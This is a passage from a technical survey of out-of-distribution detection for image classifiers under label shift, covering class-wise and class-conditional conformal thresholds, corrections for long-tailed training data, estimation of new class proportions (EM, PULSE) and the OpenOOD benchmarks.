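Under label shift, the images within each class keep the same distribution, and so do their scores. For a fixed threshold $\tau$, each class $y$ therefore keeps its own false alarm rate $f_y = P(S(x) \ge \tau \mid y)$. The overall rate is the average of these, weighted by the class proportions:

$$f = \sum_y p(y)\, f_y$$

Suppose the detector flags 2% of zebras and 8% of impala. With equal numbers of each, the false alarm rate is 5%. If impala make up 90% of the animals in the second reserve, the rate rises to 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.4%. The overall rate stays the same under every change of mix only if the detector flags both species at the same rate.

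AUROC averages over classes in the same way. Let $\text{AUROC}_y$ be the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random image of class $y$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_y p(y)\,\text{AUROC}_y$$

If AUROC is 95% for zebras and 80% for impala, the overall AUROC is 87.5% on an even mix and 81.5% when impala make up 90%. AUROC therefore depends on the mix of known classes, though not on the share of OOD inputs. The missed detection rate at a fixed threshold doesn't change with the mix because it is computed only from OOD images, but it will change if the team moves the threshold to restore 5% false alarms.

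### Simulated label shift and class-wise thresholds

Guarrera and colleagues measured the size of these effects on seven trained classifiers. In one simulation, they drew 100,000 pairs of random class mixes for a CIFAR-10 classifier (one passage of the paper gives 10,000). They set the threshold for 5% false alarms on one mix and measured the false alarm rate on the other. The measured rate typically differed from 5% by about one percentage point, and the rates spread further from 5% as the difference between the two mixes grew.

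The formula for $f$ predicts a change of roughly this size. The standard deviation of the class rates was 1.9 points, and two random mixes of ten classes differ by about 0.4 in Euclidean distance, which gives a typical change of 0.8 points. Among 10,000 photographs with 1% OOD, one extra point adds 99 false alarms, more than the 75 correct alarms in the earlier example. Guarrera and colleagues add that an attacker could flood a system with false alarms by sending it images from the worst-affected classes.

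They instead give each predicted class its own threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out images that the classifier assigns to that class. In each of the 1,000 runs of a second simulation, they repeated the images of each class by a random factor between 1 and 10. With a single threshold for all classes, acceptance rates differed between classes and from run to run, whereas class-wise thresholds kept them almost exactly at 95%.

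The table gives the results for the maximum-logit score. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

| Known classes and network | Acceptance by class, one threshold | Acceptance by class, class-wise | Missed detections, one threshold → class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 91.2–97.5% | 94.9–95.0% | 39% → 42% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 88.9–98.3% | 94.9–95.0% | 39% → 39% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 91.0–96.7% | 94.9–95.0% | 8% → 8% |
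| GTSRB, AlexNet | 75.9–100% | 93.3–95.0% | 33% → 35% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 83.8–100% | 93.9–95.0% | 73% → 71% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 82.5–100% | 93.8–95.0% | 72% → 69% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 72.9–100% | 90.0–94.9% | 57% → 65% |

With a single threshold, the detector flagged 27% of the images in one ImageNet class and none in another. Other scores could be far more uneven across classes. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the logits of known images, flagged 99.2% of the images in one traffic-sign class.

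Class-wise thresholds increased missed detections most on ImageNet, where the miss rate with the energy score also rose from 58% to 66%, but slightly reduced them on CIFAR-100. One likely reason for the differences is that OOD images don't spread evenly over the predicted classes. The CIFAR-100 classifier assigned most house numbers to a single class, so the result on that test set depends heavily on whether this class gets a looser or a stricter threshold.

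### Were the thresholds tested on new images?

The class-wise acceptance rates are too regular to be measurements on new images. For CIFAR-10, their standard deviation across classes was 0.03 percentage points. Even with perfect thresholds, rates measured on 1,000 images per class would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

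The spread was also the same for every score tested, at 0.03 points for CIFAR-10, 0.39 for traffic signs and 0.31 for CIFAR-100. On new images, different scores would produce different errors.

Both patterns make sense if Guarrera and colleagues set and tested the thresholds on the same images. The thresholds would then accept 95% of the images in each class, rounded down to a whole number, whatever the score. With 30 images, they would accept 28, or 93.3%, which is the lowest rate in the traffic-sign row. With ten, they would accept nine, or 90.0%, which is the lowest rate for ImageNet. The near-constant 95% therefore almost certainly results from this arithmetic and doesn't show that class-wise thresholds would hold on new data.

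A rough calculation can estimate how well new class-wise thresholds would do. Some of the variation between classes under a single threshold is due to chance, and subtracting the chance variance leaves an estimate of the real differences. Class-wise thresholds would remove these differences but add errors, because each threshold would be set from fewer images. The last column assumes that each class has as many separate calibration images as test images. All spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

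| Known classes | Images per class | Measured spread, one threshold | Expected from chance | Estimated real spread | Expected spread, class-wise thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 50 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Class-wise thresholds should cut the differences between classes by more than half on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 they would only replace real differences with errors in the thresholds. These errors would have the same effect under label shift, because the thresholds stay fixed while the class mix changes. On ImageNet, class-wise thresholds would help somewhat, but missed detections would rise from 57% to 65%, which is a large increase for a modest gain.

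Rare classes have the worst thresholds, as Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge. If a class has fewer than 19 calibration images, its conformal p-values can't fall to 5%, so a detector that meets the guarantee would have to accept every image assigned to that class. A reserve's rarest species may well have fewer than 19 photographs, and it could become common after deployment.

### Misclassified images

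Class-wise thresholds have another weakness that more data won't fix. They control the false alarm rate for each predicted class, but label shift changes the proportions of the true classes, which differ from the predicted classes whenever the classifier makes mistakes.

Suppose a calibration set contains 1,000 impala and 1,000 gazelles. The classifier labels every impala correctly but takes 200 of the gazelles for impala. Misclassified images tend to get unconfident predictions, so the detector flags them more often:

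| Predicted class | True class | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impala | Impala | 1,000 | 20 |
| Impala | Gazelle | 200 | 40 |
| Gazelle | Gazelle | 800 | 40 |

The two thresholds work as intended, flagging 60 of the 1,200 images labelled impala and 40 of the 800 labelled gazelle, or 5% of each. But the detector flags 2% of true impala and 8% of true gazelles. If gazelles come to make up 90% of the animals, the false alarm rate rises to 7.4%, the same as in the earlier example with a single threshold.

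This matters little for a classifier that is right 95% of the time, as on CIFAR-10, but it could matter a lot on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels about a quarter of the images.

### Testing every known class

Class-conditional conformal methods avoid this problem by comparing an image with every known class in turn, ignoring the classifier's choice. They need a score $S_y(x)$ for how badly an image fits class $y$, such as the Mahalanobis distance to that class. The p-value for class $y$ uses only the $n_y$ calibration images of that class:

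$$p_y(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : y_i = y,\; S_y(x_i) \ge S_y(x)\}}{n_y+1}$$

The classes with a p-value above 5% form the prediction set. If the set is empty, the image fits no known class and the detector flags it.

A gazelle can be flagged only if it fails the gazelle test, which happens to at most 5% of gazelles, no matter how many the classifier mistakes for impala. The same holds for every other class, so the overall false alarm rate is at most 5% for any mix of known classes, on average over calibration sets. The proof assumes exchangeability only within each class, which label shift preserves.

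Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, built a detector called BCOPS on this idea. It also uses unlabelled images from deployment to learn scores that suit the new mixture. According to *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection* (2023), BCOPS allows the known classes to change proportions while outliers appear, as long as the distribution of images within each known class stays the same. This is open-set label shift, as in the second reserve when an aardvark also arrives. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) measures performance partly by the share of outliers that get an empty set, which is the detection rate.

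The drawback is again missed detections, because an OOD image is detected only if it fails the test for every known class. If an image of an aardvark had a 95% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it would fail all ten only 60% of the time. Real tests are correlated, so fewer detections should be missed. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) describes the class-conditional approach as "inherently robust to changes in class proportions" but also found that, when the proportions stayed the same, it produced larger prediction sets than the ordinary method, and larger sets are less often empty.

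Rare classes cause even more problems here than with thresholds for predicted classes. A class with fewer than $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration images belongs to every prediction set, a limit that *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) also points out. At $\alpha$ = 5%, one species with 18 calibration photographs would therefore prevent the detector from flagging any image. Above this minimum, thresholds for small classes are still imprecise, as *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) notes.

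One way around this is to pool classes whose scores have similar distributions and set one threshold per group, as Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) do in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*. Classes with too little data to group share a general threshold. Ding and colleagues measured how often prediction sets contain the true class. They did not measure how well empty sets detect OOD images, but the same thresholds determine both. With a single threshold on ImageNet and a target of 90%, the sets included the true class for 99.2% of flamingos but only 50.8% of water jugs.

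The table shows their ImageNet results with a softmax score. A class's coverage is how often its images get a set that includes the true class. The gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between a class's coverage and the 90% target.

| Calibration images per class | Gap: one threshold / class-wise / grouped | Average set size: one threshold / class-wise / grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 / 7.7 / 4.9 | 1.9 / 354.4 / 2.5 |
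| 20 | 5.2 / 5.4 / 3.9 | 1.9 / 23.0 / 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 / 3.4 / 3.1 | 1.9 / 5.1 / 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 / 2.8 / 2.8 | 1.9 / 4.2 / 2.7 |

With ten images per class, separate thresholds gave less even results across classes than a single threshold, and they produced sets of 354 classes, which would almost never be empty. Grouping worked at least as well as separate thresholds in every row. Ding and colleagues recommend separate thresholds only if even the rarest class has about 100 calibration images. Grouping slightly weakens the guarantee, because the false alarm rate of a grouped class can reach $\alpha + \epsilon$ if the cumulative score distributions within the group differ by at most $\epsilon$.

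### Moving a single threshold

A team can also use a single threshold for all classes and adjust it when the class proportions change. It weights each calibration image by the new proportion of its true class divided by the old proportion, then sets the threshold at the weighted 95th percentile of the scores. This restores an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate can still differ between classes, and the method requires an estimate of the new proportions.

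The team also has to notice the change. In *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, Evans and G'Sell (2021) detect it for two-class classifiers by monitoring the predicted probabilities over time, without needing labels. Their example is a diagnostic classifier for dengue during an outbreak. The method assumes that only the class proportions change, so a new disease with similar symptoms could set off the same alarm.

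## Correcting for class proportions in training and after deployment

Class-wise thresholds change the cut-off but not the score. The score also depends on class proportions, because a classifier trained on many buffalo and few zebras treats the two species differently. Correcting the score can help when the training classes differ greatly in size or when their proportions change after deployment.

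### Why rare classes look out-of-distribution

Suppose 90% of the training photographs show buffalo and 10% show zebras. If a blurred photograph of an animal from neither class fits both classes equally well, Bayes' rule returns the class proportions, and the classifier gives buffalo a probability of 90%. A photograph of a zebra at dusk fits zebra nine times as well as buffalo, but the classifier gives zebra a probability of only 0.1 × 9/(0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1) = 50%. A softmax threshold between 50% and 90% therefore flags the zebra and accepts the other animal as a buffalo. The network also has fewer images of rare classes from which to learn good features.

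Both errors occur in practice. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined three detectors on CIFAR10-LT, a "long-tailed" subset of CIFAR-10 in which a few classes are common and the rest are increasingly rare. Its largest class has 100 times as many training images as its smallest. With all three detectors, the ID images wrongly flagged as OOD tended to come from rare classes, and the classifier tended to assign the missed OOD images to common classes.

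In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) found that Outlier Exposure distinguished common classes from OOD images better than it did rare classes. On CIFAR10-LT, the AUROC was 96.0% for common classes and 82.6% for rare ones. On CIFAR100-LT, the figures were 84.4% and 64.1%.

These datasets keep the balanced test sets of the originals, so every result on them measures detection under label shift, from very uneven class proportions in training to equal ones in testing. If the test images had the same class proportions as the training images, flagging images from rare classes as out-of-distribution more readily would be partly correct, because the ideal likelihood ratio includes those proportions.

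### Comparing the output with the class prior

The softmax score treats an even spread of probabilities as the strongest sign of an OOD image. In the example, the output for the unlisted animal matched the class proportions instead. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, therefore compare the output with the class prior. If $w_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the training data, their version of the softmax score is

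$$S(x) = -\max_i\,(p_i - w_i)$$

The unlisted animal now scores 0 and the zebra −0.4, so the detector flags the unlisted animal first. But a clear buffalo with a probability of 99% scores −0.09, close to the unlisted animal. The correction therefore helps the rare class but makes the common one somewhat harder to distinguish from unlisted animals.

For ODIN and the energy score, which don't refer to an even spread explicitly, they multiply the score by

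$$1 - \cos(p, w)$$

where $\cos(p, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the softmax output and the class prior. The factor is close to zero when the two agree, which moves the score towards the OOD end.

Their justification is a theorem that the classifier's output on any OOD image should equal the class prior, provided that OOD images and known labels are independent. This can't be literally true of a real network, because every OOD image would then produce the same output and detection would be almost trivial. An antelope that resembles an impala but belongs to none of the known classes will get a high probability of impala, whatever the class proportions. The argument is more convincing for images that don't fit any one known class better than the others.

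Jiang and colleagues tested the corrections with a ResNet-101 on a class-imbalanced sample of ImageNet. They also applied the corrections to GradNorm, a score based on the gradient of the divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution. The table gives averages over four OOD datasets.

| Score | AUROC, before → after | Missed detection rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60.0% → 60.7% | 95.4% → 94.5% |
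| ODIN | 60.7% → 77.7% | 95.5% → 72.7% |
| Energy | 59.9% → 73.0% | 95.3% → 78.8% |
| GradNorm | 71.3% → 76.1% | 80.5% → 70.1% |

Subtracting the prior hardly changes the softmax score because, with a thousand classes, the average prior is only 0.1%. The cosine doesn't have this problem, since it depends on the pattern of the probabilities and not their overall size. For GradNorm, most of the improvement came from separating rare classes from OOD images. The best corrected score still missed 70% of OOD images.

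In Outlier Exposure, the class prior can also replace the uniform distribution over classes as the training target for outliers. Miao, Pang and colleagues found that a class-prior method reached an AUROC of 92.1% on CIFAR10-LT, compared with 89.8% for ordinary Outlier Exposure. They warn that estimating the prior from class sizes can strengthen the network's bias towards common classes.

### ImOOD and its missing ratio

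ImOOD, the method of Liu, Fu and colleagues, starts from the probability that an image is ID. They relate a detector trained on uneven classes to an ideal one for even classes by

$$P_{\text{bal}}(\text{ID} \mid x) = \beta(x)\,P(\text{ID} \mid x), \qquad \beta(x) = \sum_{y=1}^{K} \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{w_y}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's softmax output and $\gamma_y(x)$ is a scaling factor. If the images within each class keep the same distribution, their formula makes the scaling factor $1/K$, or 1/2 with two classes. In the buffalo and zebra example, an image with a 95% probability of zebra gets

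$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.1} + \frac{0.05}{0.9}\right) \approx 4.8$$

and one with a 95% probability of buffalo gets about 0.8. The correction makes the apparent zebra look more familiar and the apparent buffalo slightly less so, which counters both errors.

The formula can't be right as it stands, however. If the original detector gives the apparent zebra a 50% probability of being ID, the corrected probability is 240%. The mistake is in the proof of the underlying lemma, which assumes that the overall density of images is the same under both class mixes. It isn't, because zebra-like images become more common when zebras do. The correct formula has an extra factor:

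$$P_{\text{bal}}(\text{ID} \mid x) = \beta(x)\,P(\text{ID} \mid x)\,\frac{P(x)}{P_{\text{bal}}(x)}$$

If the share of OOD images stays the same, the probability of being OOD changes by the factor $P(x)/P_{\text{bal}}(x)$ alone. The factor cancels when one probability is divided by the other, leaving

$$\frac{P_{\text{bal}}(\text{ID} \mid x)}{P_{\text{bal}}(\text{OOD} \mid x)} = \beta(x)\,\frac{P(\text{ID} \mid x)}{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}$$

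So $\beta$ multiplies the odds that an input is ID, not the probability. If that probability starts at 50%, it rises to 83% for the apparent zebra and falls to 44% for the apparent buffalo.

ImOOD avoids impossible probabilities by learning the scaling factors during training and adding a penalty whenever the corrected probability exceeds 1. The network has an extra output for the probability that an image is ID. The loss adjusts this output according to $\beta$, so a rare-class image needs a higher output to reach the same loss. After training, the detector uses the output without adjustment.

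On CIFAR10-LT, training with constant scaling factors lowered the AUROC from 90.1% to 89.8%, while learned factors that depend on the image raised it to 92.2%. The missing ratio, $P(x)/P_{\text{bal}}(x)$, may explain why, because it also depends on the image and a learned factor can stand in for it. Liu, Fu and colleagues found that the learned factors were larger for images of common classes, which they attribute to poor density estimates for rare classes. The missing ratio would produce the same pattern, because it is above 1 for images typical of common classes and below 1 for images typical of rare ones.

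The odds formula also works for class mixes that aren't even. If $q_y$ is the share of class $y$ among known animals in deployment, the factor becomes

$$\beta_q(x) = \sum_y \frac{q_y}{w_y}\,p(y \mid x)$$

When zebras fall from half of the known animals to a tenth, the correction factor for an animal that is clearly a zebra is 0.2, matching the fivefold change in the likelihood ratio that the theory predicts. A team must choose between correcting for an even mix, which gives every species the same weight, and correcting for the actual mix, which gives the fewest errors in total but flags rare species more often.

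### Other methods for long-tailed training data

*Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) tested existing detectors on long-tailed data and found that combining them with standard remedies for uneven classes did not solve the problem. Its method, PASCL, is "partial" because it applies a contrastive loss only to rare classes and outliers, and "asymmetric" because it pulls together images of the same rare class but not outliers, which have nothing in common. In later experiments by Miao, Pang and colleagues, plain energy fine-tuning had a higher AUROC than PASCL on all three standard datasets, which casts doubt on how much PASCL helps.

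COCL, Miao, Pang and colleagues' own method, gives outliers a separate class. It has three further parts:

- It learns a reference point for each rare class and pulls that class's images towards it, away from outliers.
- It pushes outliers away from images of common classes.
- At test time, it subtracts a multiple of $\log w_y$ from each known class's logit and leaves the outlier logit unchanged.

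The last part was the most useful by itself, raising the AUROC on CIFAR10-LT from 89.9% to 92.1%. If the multiple is 1, the odds of being ID become

$$\frac{\sum_y e^{\ell_y}/w_y}{e^{\ell_{\text{outlier}}}}$$

This is the odds correction above with constant scaling factors, apart from a factor of $K$ that doesn't affect the ranking. By comparison, when Liu, Fu and colleagues multiplied a trained detector's probability by $\beta$ with constant factors, the AUROC rose only from 90.1% to 90.3%. The two experiments used different detectors, but the results are consistent with the view that $\beta$ should multiply the odds.

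AdaptOD, which Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation*, introduced, keeps learning after deployment. It records the average of $e^{\ell_j}$ for each class $j$ over the inputs it has flagged, starting from the average over the training outliers. With $A_j$ for this average, the score is

$$S(x) = -\sum_j \frac{e^{\ell_j}}{1 + A_j}$$

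Suppose flagged images average 9 for buffalo and 1 for zebra. An unlisted animal with values of 20 and 1 has a sum of 21, and a zebra with values of 2 and 15 has a sum of 17. An uncorrected detector flags lower sums first, so it would flag the zebra first. Dividing the buffalo values by 10 and the zebra values by 2 changes the sums to 2.5 and 7.7, so the detector would flag the unlisted animal first.

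AdaptOD also fine-tunes the network with a loss that evens out the energies of the classes. On CIFAR100-LT its AUROC was 81.9%, compared with 83.6% for a version given labels showing which test images were OOD. Wrongly flagged zebras could still raise the zebra average, making the next zebra more likely to be flagged. This risk should be greatest when there are few real OOD images.

Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build a graph that links each image to those with the most similar features. The features come from a network pretrained on a large image collection and adjusted to the new data. A graph network combines each image's features with those of its neighbours, then classifies the image.

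The table compares the methods by AUROC. All except the first use outliers in training.

| Method | Additional data | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | – | 72.3% | 61.0% | 53.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | – | 89.8% | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| PASCL | – | 91.0% | 73.3% | 68.0% |
| COCL | – | 93.3% | 78.3% | 71.9% |
| COCL with ImOOD | – | 93.6% | 78.5% | 75.8% |
| AdaptOD | unlabelled test images | 94.7% | 81.9% | 74.3% |
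| Graph method | pretraining, other test images | 97.4% | 85.1% | 74.8% |

ImOOD's gains over COCL on the two CIFAR sets are smaller than the variation between COCL's training runs. On ImageNet-LT, the gain is about two points relative to the 73.9% that Liu, Fu and colleagues measured when they ran COCL themselves.

Pretraining accounts for much of the graph method's lead. On CIFAR10-LT, adding the graph to a network trained from scratch lowered the AUROC from 89.8% to 84.3%, while adding it to a pretrained network raised the AUROC from 91.4% to 96.3%. The fairest baseline is the softmax score on a fine-tuned pretrained network, which reached 94.1% on CIFAR10-LT and 79.0% on CIFAR100-LT. The graph also links test images to one another, so an image's score can depend on the other images in the batch.

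Missed detection rates are harder to compare across these papers because PASCL and COCL define "FPR95" in opposite ways, and some later tables appear to mix the two definitions. For Outlier Exposure on CIFAR10-LT, Liu, Fu and colleagues list an FPR95 of 34.7% and Miao, Pang and colleagues list 53.2%, though both list the same AUROC.

### Estimating a new class mix

The class proportions after deployment, $q_y$, are unknown, but we can estimate them from unlabelled images if label shift is the only change. The simplest estimate uses the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for images of each true class. Label shift doesn't change these rates. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* developed this approach for arbitrary classifiers.

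Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images of class A and 80% of images of class B. If it predicts A for 41% of the new images, the share $q$ of class A must satisfy

$$0.9\,q + 0.2\,(1 - q) = 0.41$$

so A makes up 30%. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate, but inaccuracy magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 new images, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.2 percentage points. If the classifier were right on only 60% of A and 50% of B, it would be about 16 points.

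Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses the predicted probabilities instead of just the predicted classes. It begins with the training proportions and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each image's class probabilities by $q_y/w_y$, using the current estimate of $q$, and rescale them to add up to 1.
2. Average these probabilities over all the new images to get the next estimate of $q$.

Suppose the classifier above learned from equal numbers of A and B and reports only the predicted class. An image predicted to be A then has an 82% probability of being A, and an image predicted to be B has an 11% probability of being A. EM's successive estimates of A's share of the deployment images are 40%, 35%, 33% and 32%, converging to the correct 30%. When the classifier reports full probabilities, EM can use more information than the confusion matrix provides, but it needs those probabilities to be accurate,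 and neural networks are often overconfident.

Both methods fail when a new class appears. Suppose 20% of the images now show a new species that the classifier always labels A, while A still makes up 30% of the known animals. The classifier predicts A for 0.8 × 41% + 20% = 52.8% of images, and the estimate for A becomes (0.528 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 47%. The error can't be detected from the predictions, because an ordinary increase in A would look the same.

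### When can the proportions be known?

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies this problem, called open-set label shift, with a single new class. The aim is to estimate the proportion of every class, including the new one, and to build a classifier that recognises the new class.

Without further assumptions this is impossible, even with unlimited data. In the example, the images are 24% A, 56% B and 20% new. But they could equally be 12% A, 28% B and 60% new, if two thirds of the "new" class looked exactly like known animals. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* that, in general, any fraction of the known classes can be moved into the new class without changing the overall distribution.

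Garg and colleagues proved that the class proportions can be determined only if there is a set of inputs that never come from the new class and on which no known class's distribution is a linear combination of the others. This condition, which they call weak positivity, is not sufficient, because two such sets can exist and imply different proportions.

Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

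- **Strong positivity:** every known class has some inputs that no other class produces, including the new one.
- **Separability:** the new class never overlaps with any known class, and the known classes' distributions are linearly independent.

Strong positivity makes a known class's share of the new data easy to calculate. Suppose 40% of zebra photographs show a striped flank so clearly that the animal could be nothing else. If 4% of the new photographs show such a flank, zebras make up 4/40, or 10%, of the animals in them. This estimate holds even if other zebra photographs look like photographs of the new species.

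### The PULSE algorithm

Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, relies on strong positivity. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. For each known class, find a range of high predicted probabilities that should contain almost only that class. Divide the share of new images in this range by the share of the class's held-out labelled images in it, as in the zebra calculation.
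3. Rescale the estimates to add up to 1, which gives the mix among known classes only.
4. Resample the labelled images to match this mix. The new images are now a mixture of two groups, one that looks like the resampled images and one from the new class.
5. Train a second network to separate known images from the new class, using the resampled images as known examples and the unlabelled images as provisional examples of the new class. Alternate between estimating the new class's share and training. If the current estimate is 20%, ignore the 80% of unlabelled images that look most like known ones when training on the new class.
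6. Combine the networks. The second gives the probability that an image is known, and the first divides this probability among the known classes, after adjustment for the new mix.

Step 3 prevents small errors from adding up. The high-probability range usually contains a few images of other classes, so the estimates for known classes tend to be too high. If we estimated each known class separately and called the remainder new, overestimating each of 50 classes by 0.4 percentage points would make the new class's share 20 points too low. Rescaling cancels any error that affects all the classes in the same proportion.

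The experiments covered photographs, newsgroup posts, cell data, tumour images and skin diseases. For each dataset, Garg and colleagues merged some classes into one new class and gave the others random proportions. The table compares PULSE with the simpler method. Accuracy covers both known and new classes, and the error is the difference between the true and estimated share of the new class, in percentage points.

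| Dataset | Accuracy, original classifier | Accuracy, separate estimates | Accuracy, PULSE | Error, separate estimates | Error, PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 83.6% | 86.1% | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.6% | 36.3% | 63.4% | 29.8 | 7.8 |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 32.0% | 50.7% | 58.0% | 39.4 | 5.4 |
| Newsgroups | 39.3% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 37.3 | 6.1 |
| Tabula Muris (cells) | 33.8% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 30.7 | 5.8 |
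| BreakHis (tumours) | 70.0% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 41.4% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 31.3 | 4.3 |

PULSE was best in every row, but the new class made up between 22% and 64% of the images. A five-point error is tolerable at those levels but would make the method useless for finding a species that appears in 1% of photographs. The proven error bound also grows quickly with the number of classes. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, ten times as many classes require a thousand times as many labelled images to keep the same guarantee on that part of the error.

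The method is most vulnerable in step 2, which assumes that the classifier rarely gives a new species a very high probability of being a known one. Networks often make this mistake. If aardvarks fall in the high-probability range for zebras, the estimate for zebras will be too high. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that PULSE can fail without a nearly pure range, and they didn't test it on images whose appearance had also changed.

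### Two estimators from 2025

*Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference* (Ye et al., 2025) starts from an existing classifier and a detector that separates ID from OOD inputs. The method first estimates the share of OOD inputs that corresponds to the detector's output before the shift, then uses EM to estimate the class mix after the shift, and finally re-estimates the new share of OOD inputs under weaker assumptions about the detector. The first step matters because EM compares new proportions with old ones, and the labelled training data contain no OOD class to count. These estimates can correct the original classifier without retraining, whereas PULSE has to train a second network.

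The method of Liu, Liu and colleagues allows the new class to overlap with known classes everywhere. It assumes that the density of every class $k$, including the new one, is related to that of a reference class by

$$f_k(x) = f_0(x)\,e^{a_k + b_k^\top \phi(x)}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a chosen set of features, such as those from a pretrained network, and $f_0$ can have any shape. The two Gaussians from the theory, with means 0 and 2, fit this model, because the ratio of their densities is $e^{2x-2}$. They also overlap everywhere, so if one is the known class and the other the new class, neither of Garg and colleagues' conditions holds.

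The model makes the proportions identifiable by restricting the distribution of the new class. An even mixture of the two Gaussians has a density ratio of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{2x-2}$, which doesn't have the required form, so moving known images into the new class would violate the model. The proof also requires the coefficients $b_k$ to differ between classes and the new class to have a share above zero.

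The estimates come from another version of EM. The first step gives every unlabelled image a probability for each class, including the new one. The second step averages these probabilities to update the proportions and fits a logistic regression to the labelled and unlabelled images together. Liu, Liu and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for the proportions, which PULSE lacks. They report more accurate estimates and classification than existing methods in simulations and on real data.

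The assumption is mild for the known classes, because a classifier with a linear last layer already implies density ratios of this form. It is much harder to check for the new class, which has no labelled examples. If the features leave out whatever distinguishes an aardvark, the model can't recover that information.

### What a batch of unlabelled images adds

A detector that judges one image at a time knows neither the share of OOD images nor what they look like. A batch from deployment contains information about both. Let $p'_{\text{in}}$ be the density of known images in their new proportions, $r(x)$ the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p'_{\text{in}}(x)$, and $\pi$ the share of OOD images. Then

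$$\frac{p_{\text{deployment}}(x)}{p'_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1 - \pi) + \pi\, r(x)$$

The left side increases with $r(x)$, so it ranks images in the ideal order. A network can estimate the left side by learning to tell deployment images from reweighted training images, without OOD labels or knowing $\pi$. The impossibility theorems don't apply because they cover algorithms that learn from ID data alone, and this one also learns from deployment images.

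Without the reweighting, a species that has become more common also looks new. In Garg and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained to separate deployment images from unweighted training images misjudged the new class's share by 33 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for PULSE. On CIFAR-100, the network trained without reweighting estimated the share slightly better than PULSE did, but its accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 63.4% for PULSE.

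Rare new classes are still hard to detect because small errors in the estimated class proportions can hide them. If 1% of images are OOD and the team underestimates the number of zebras by a tenth, zebras will look as suspicious as images with a likelihood ratio of about 10. The team also has to wait for enough examples, since at that rate 10,000 photographs contain only 100 of the new species. It still needs a detector that judges each image separately to find the first ones.

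## Standardised benchmarks that compare the families

Most of the detectors described so far come from papers that chose their own networks, test images and tuning rules. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) set out to run these detectors under the same conditions. They complained that some papers reported results only for datasets on which their method did well, that some tests were saturated, with scores above 99%, and that papers using the same datasets prepared the images differently. Their software includes 35 reimplemented methods, several of them from neighbouring fields such as anomaly detection.

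Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, surveyed the test sets of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern. They also criticised training or tuning detectors on the OOD images used for testing, as in the original ODIN and Mahalanobis experiments. The first version of OpenOOD had a related flaw because its training outliers included classes from the OOD test sets, which made recognising those classes ordinary supervised learning.

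Version 1.5 fixed three things:

- **Validation data.** Detectors with adjustable settings are tuned on separate images. For CIFAR these are 1,000 known images and 1,000 images from 20 TinyImageNet classes that the test leaves out. For ImageNet they are 5,000 known images and 1,763 from OpenImage-O, a varied photo collection.
- **Training outliers.** Methods such as Outlier Exposure may use only classes that are absent from the test. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues started from the 800 ImageNet classes outside TinyImageNet and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR classes.
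- **Networks.** Every threshold-based method runs on the same trained classifiers. On the three smaller benchmarks, the scores are averages over three training runs.

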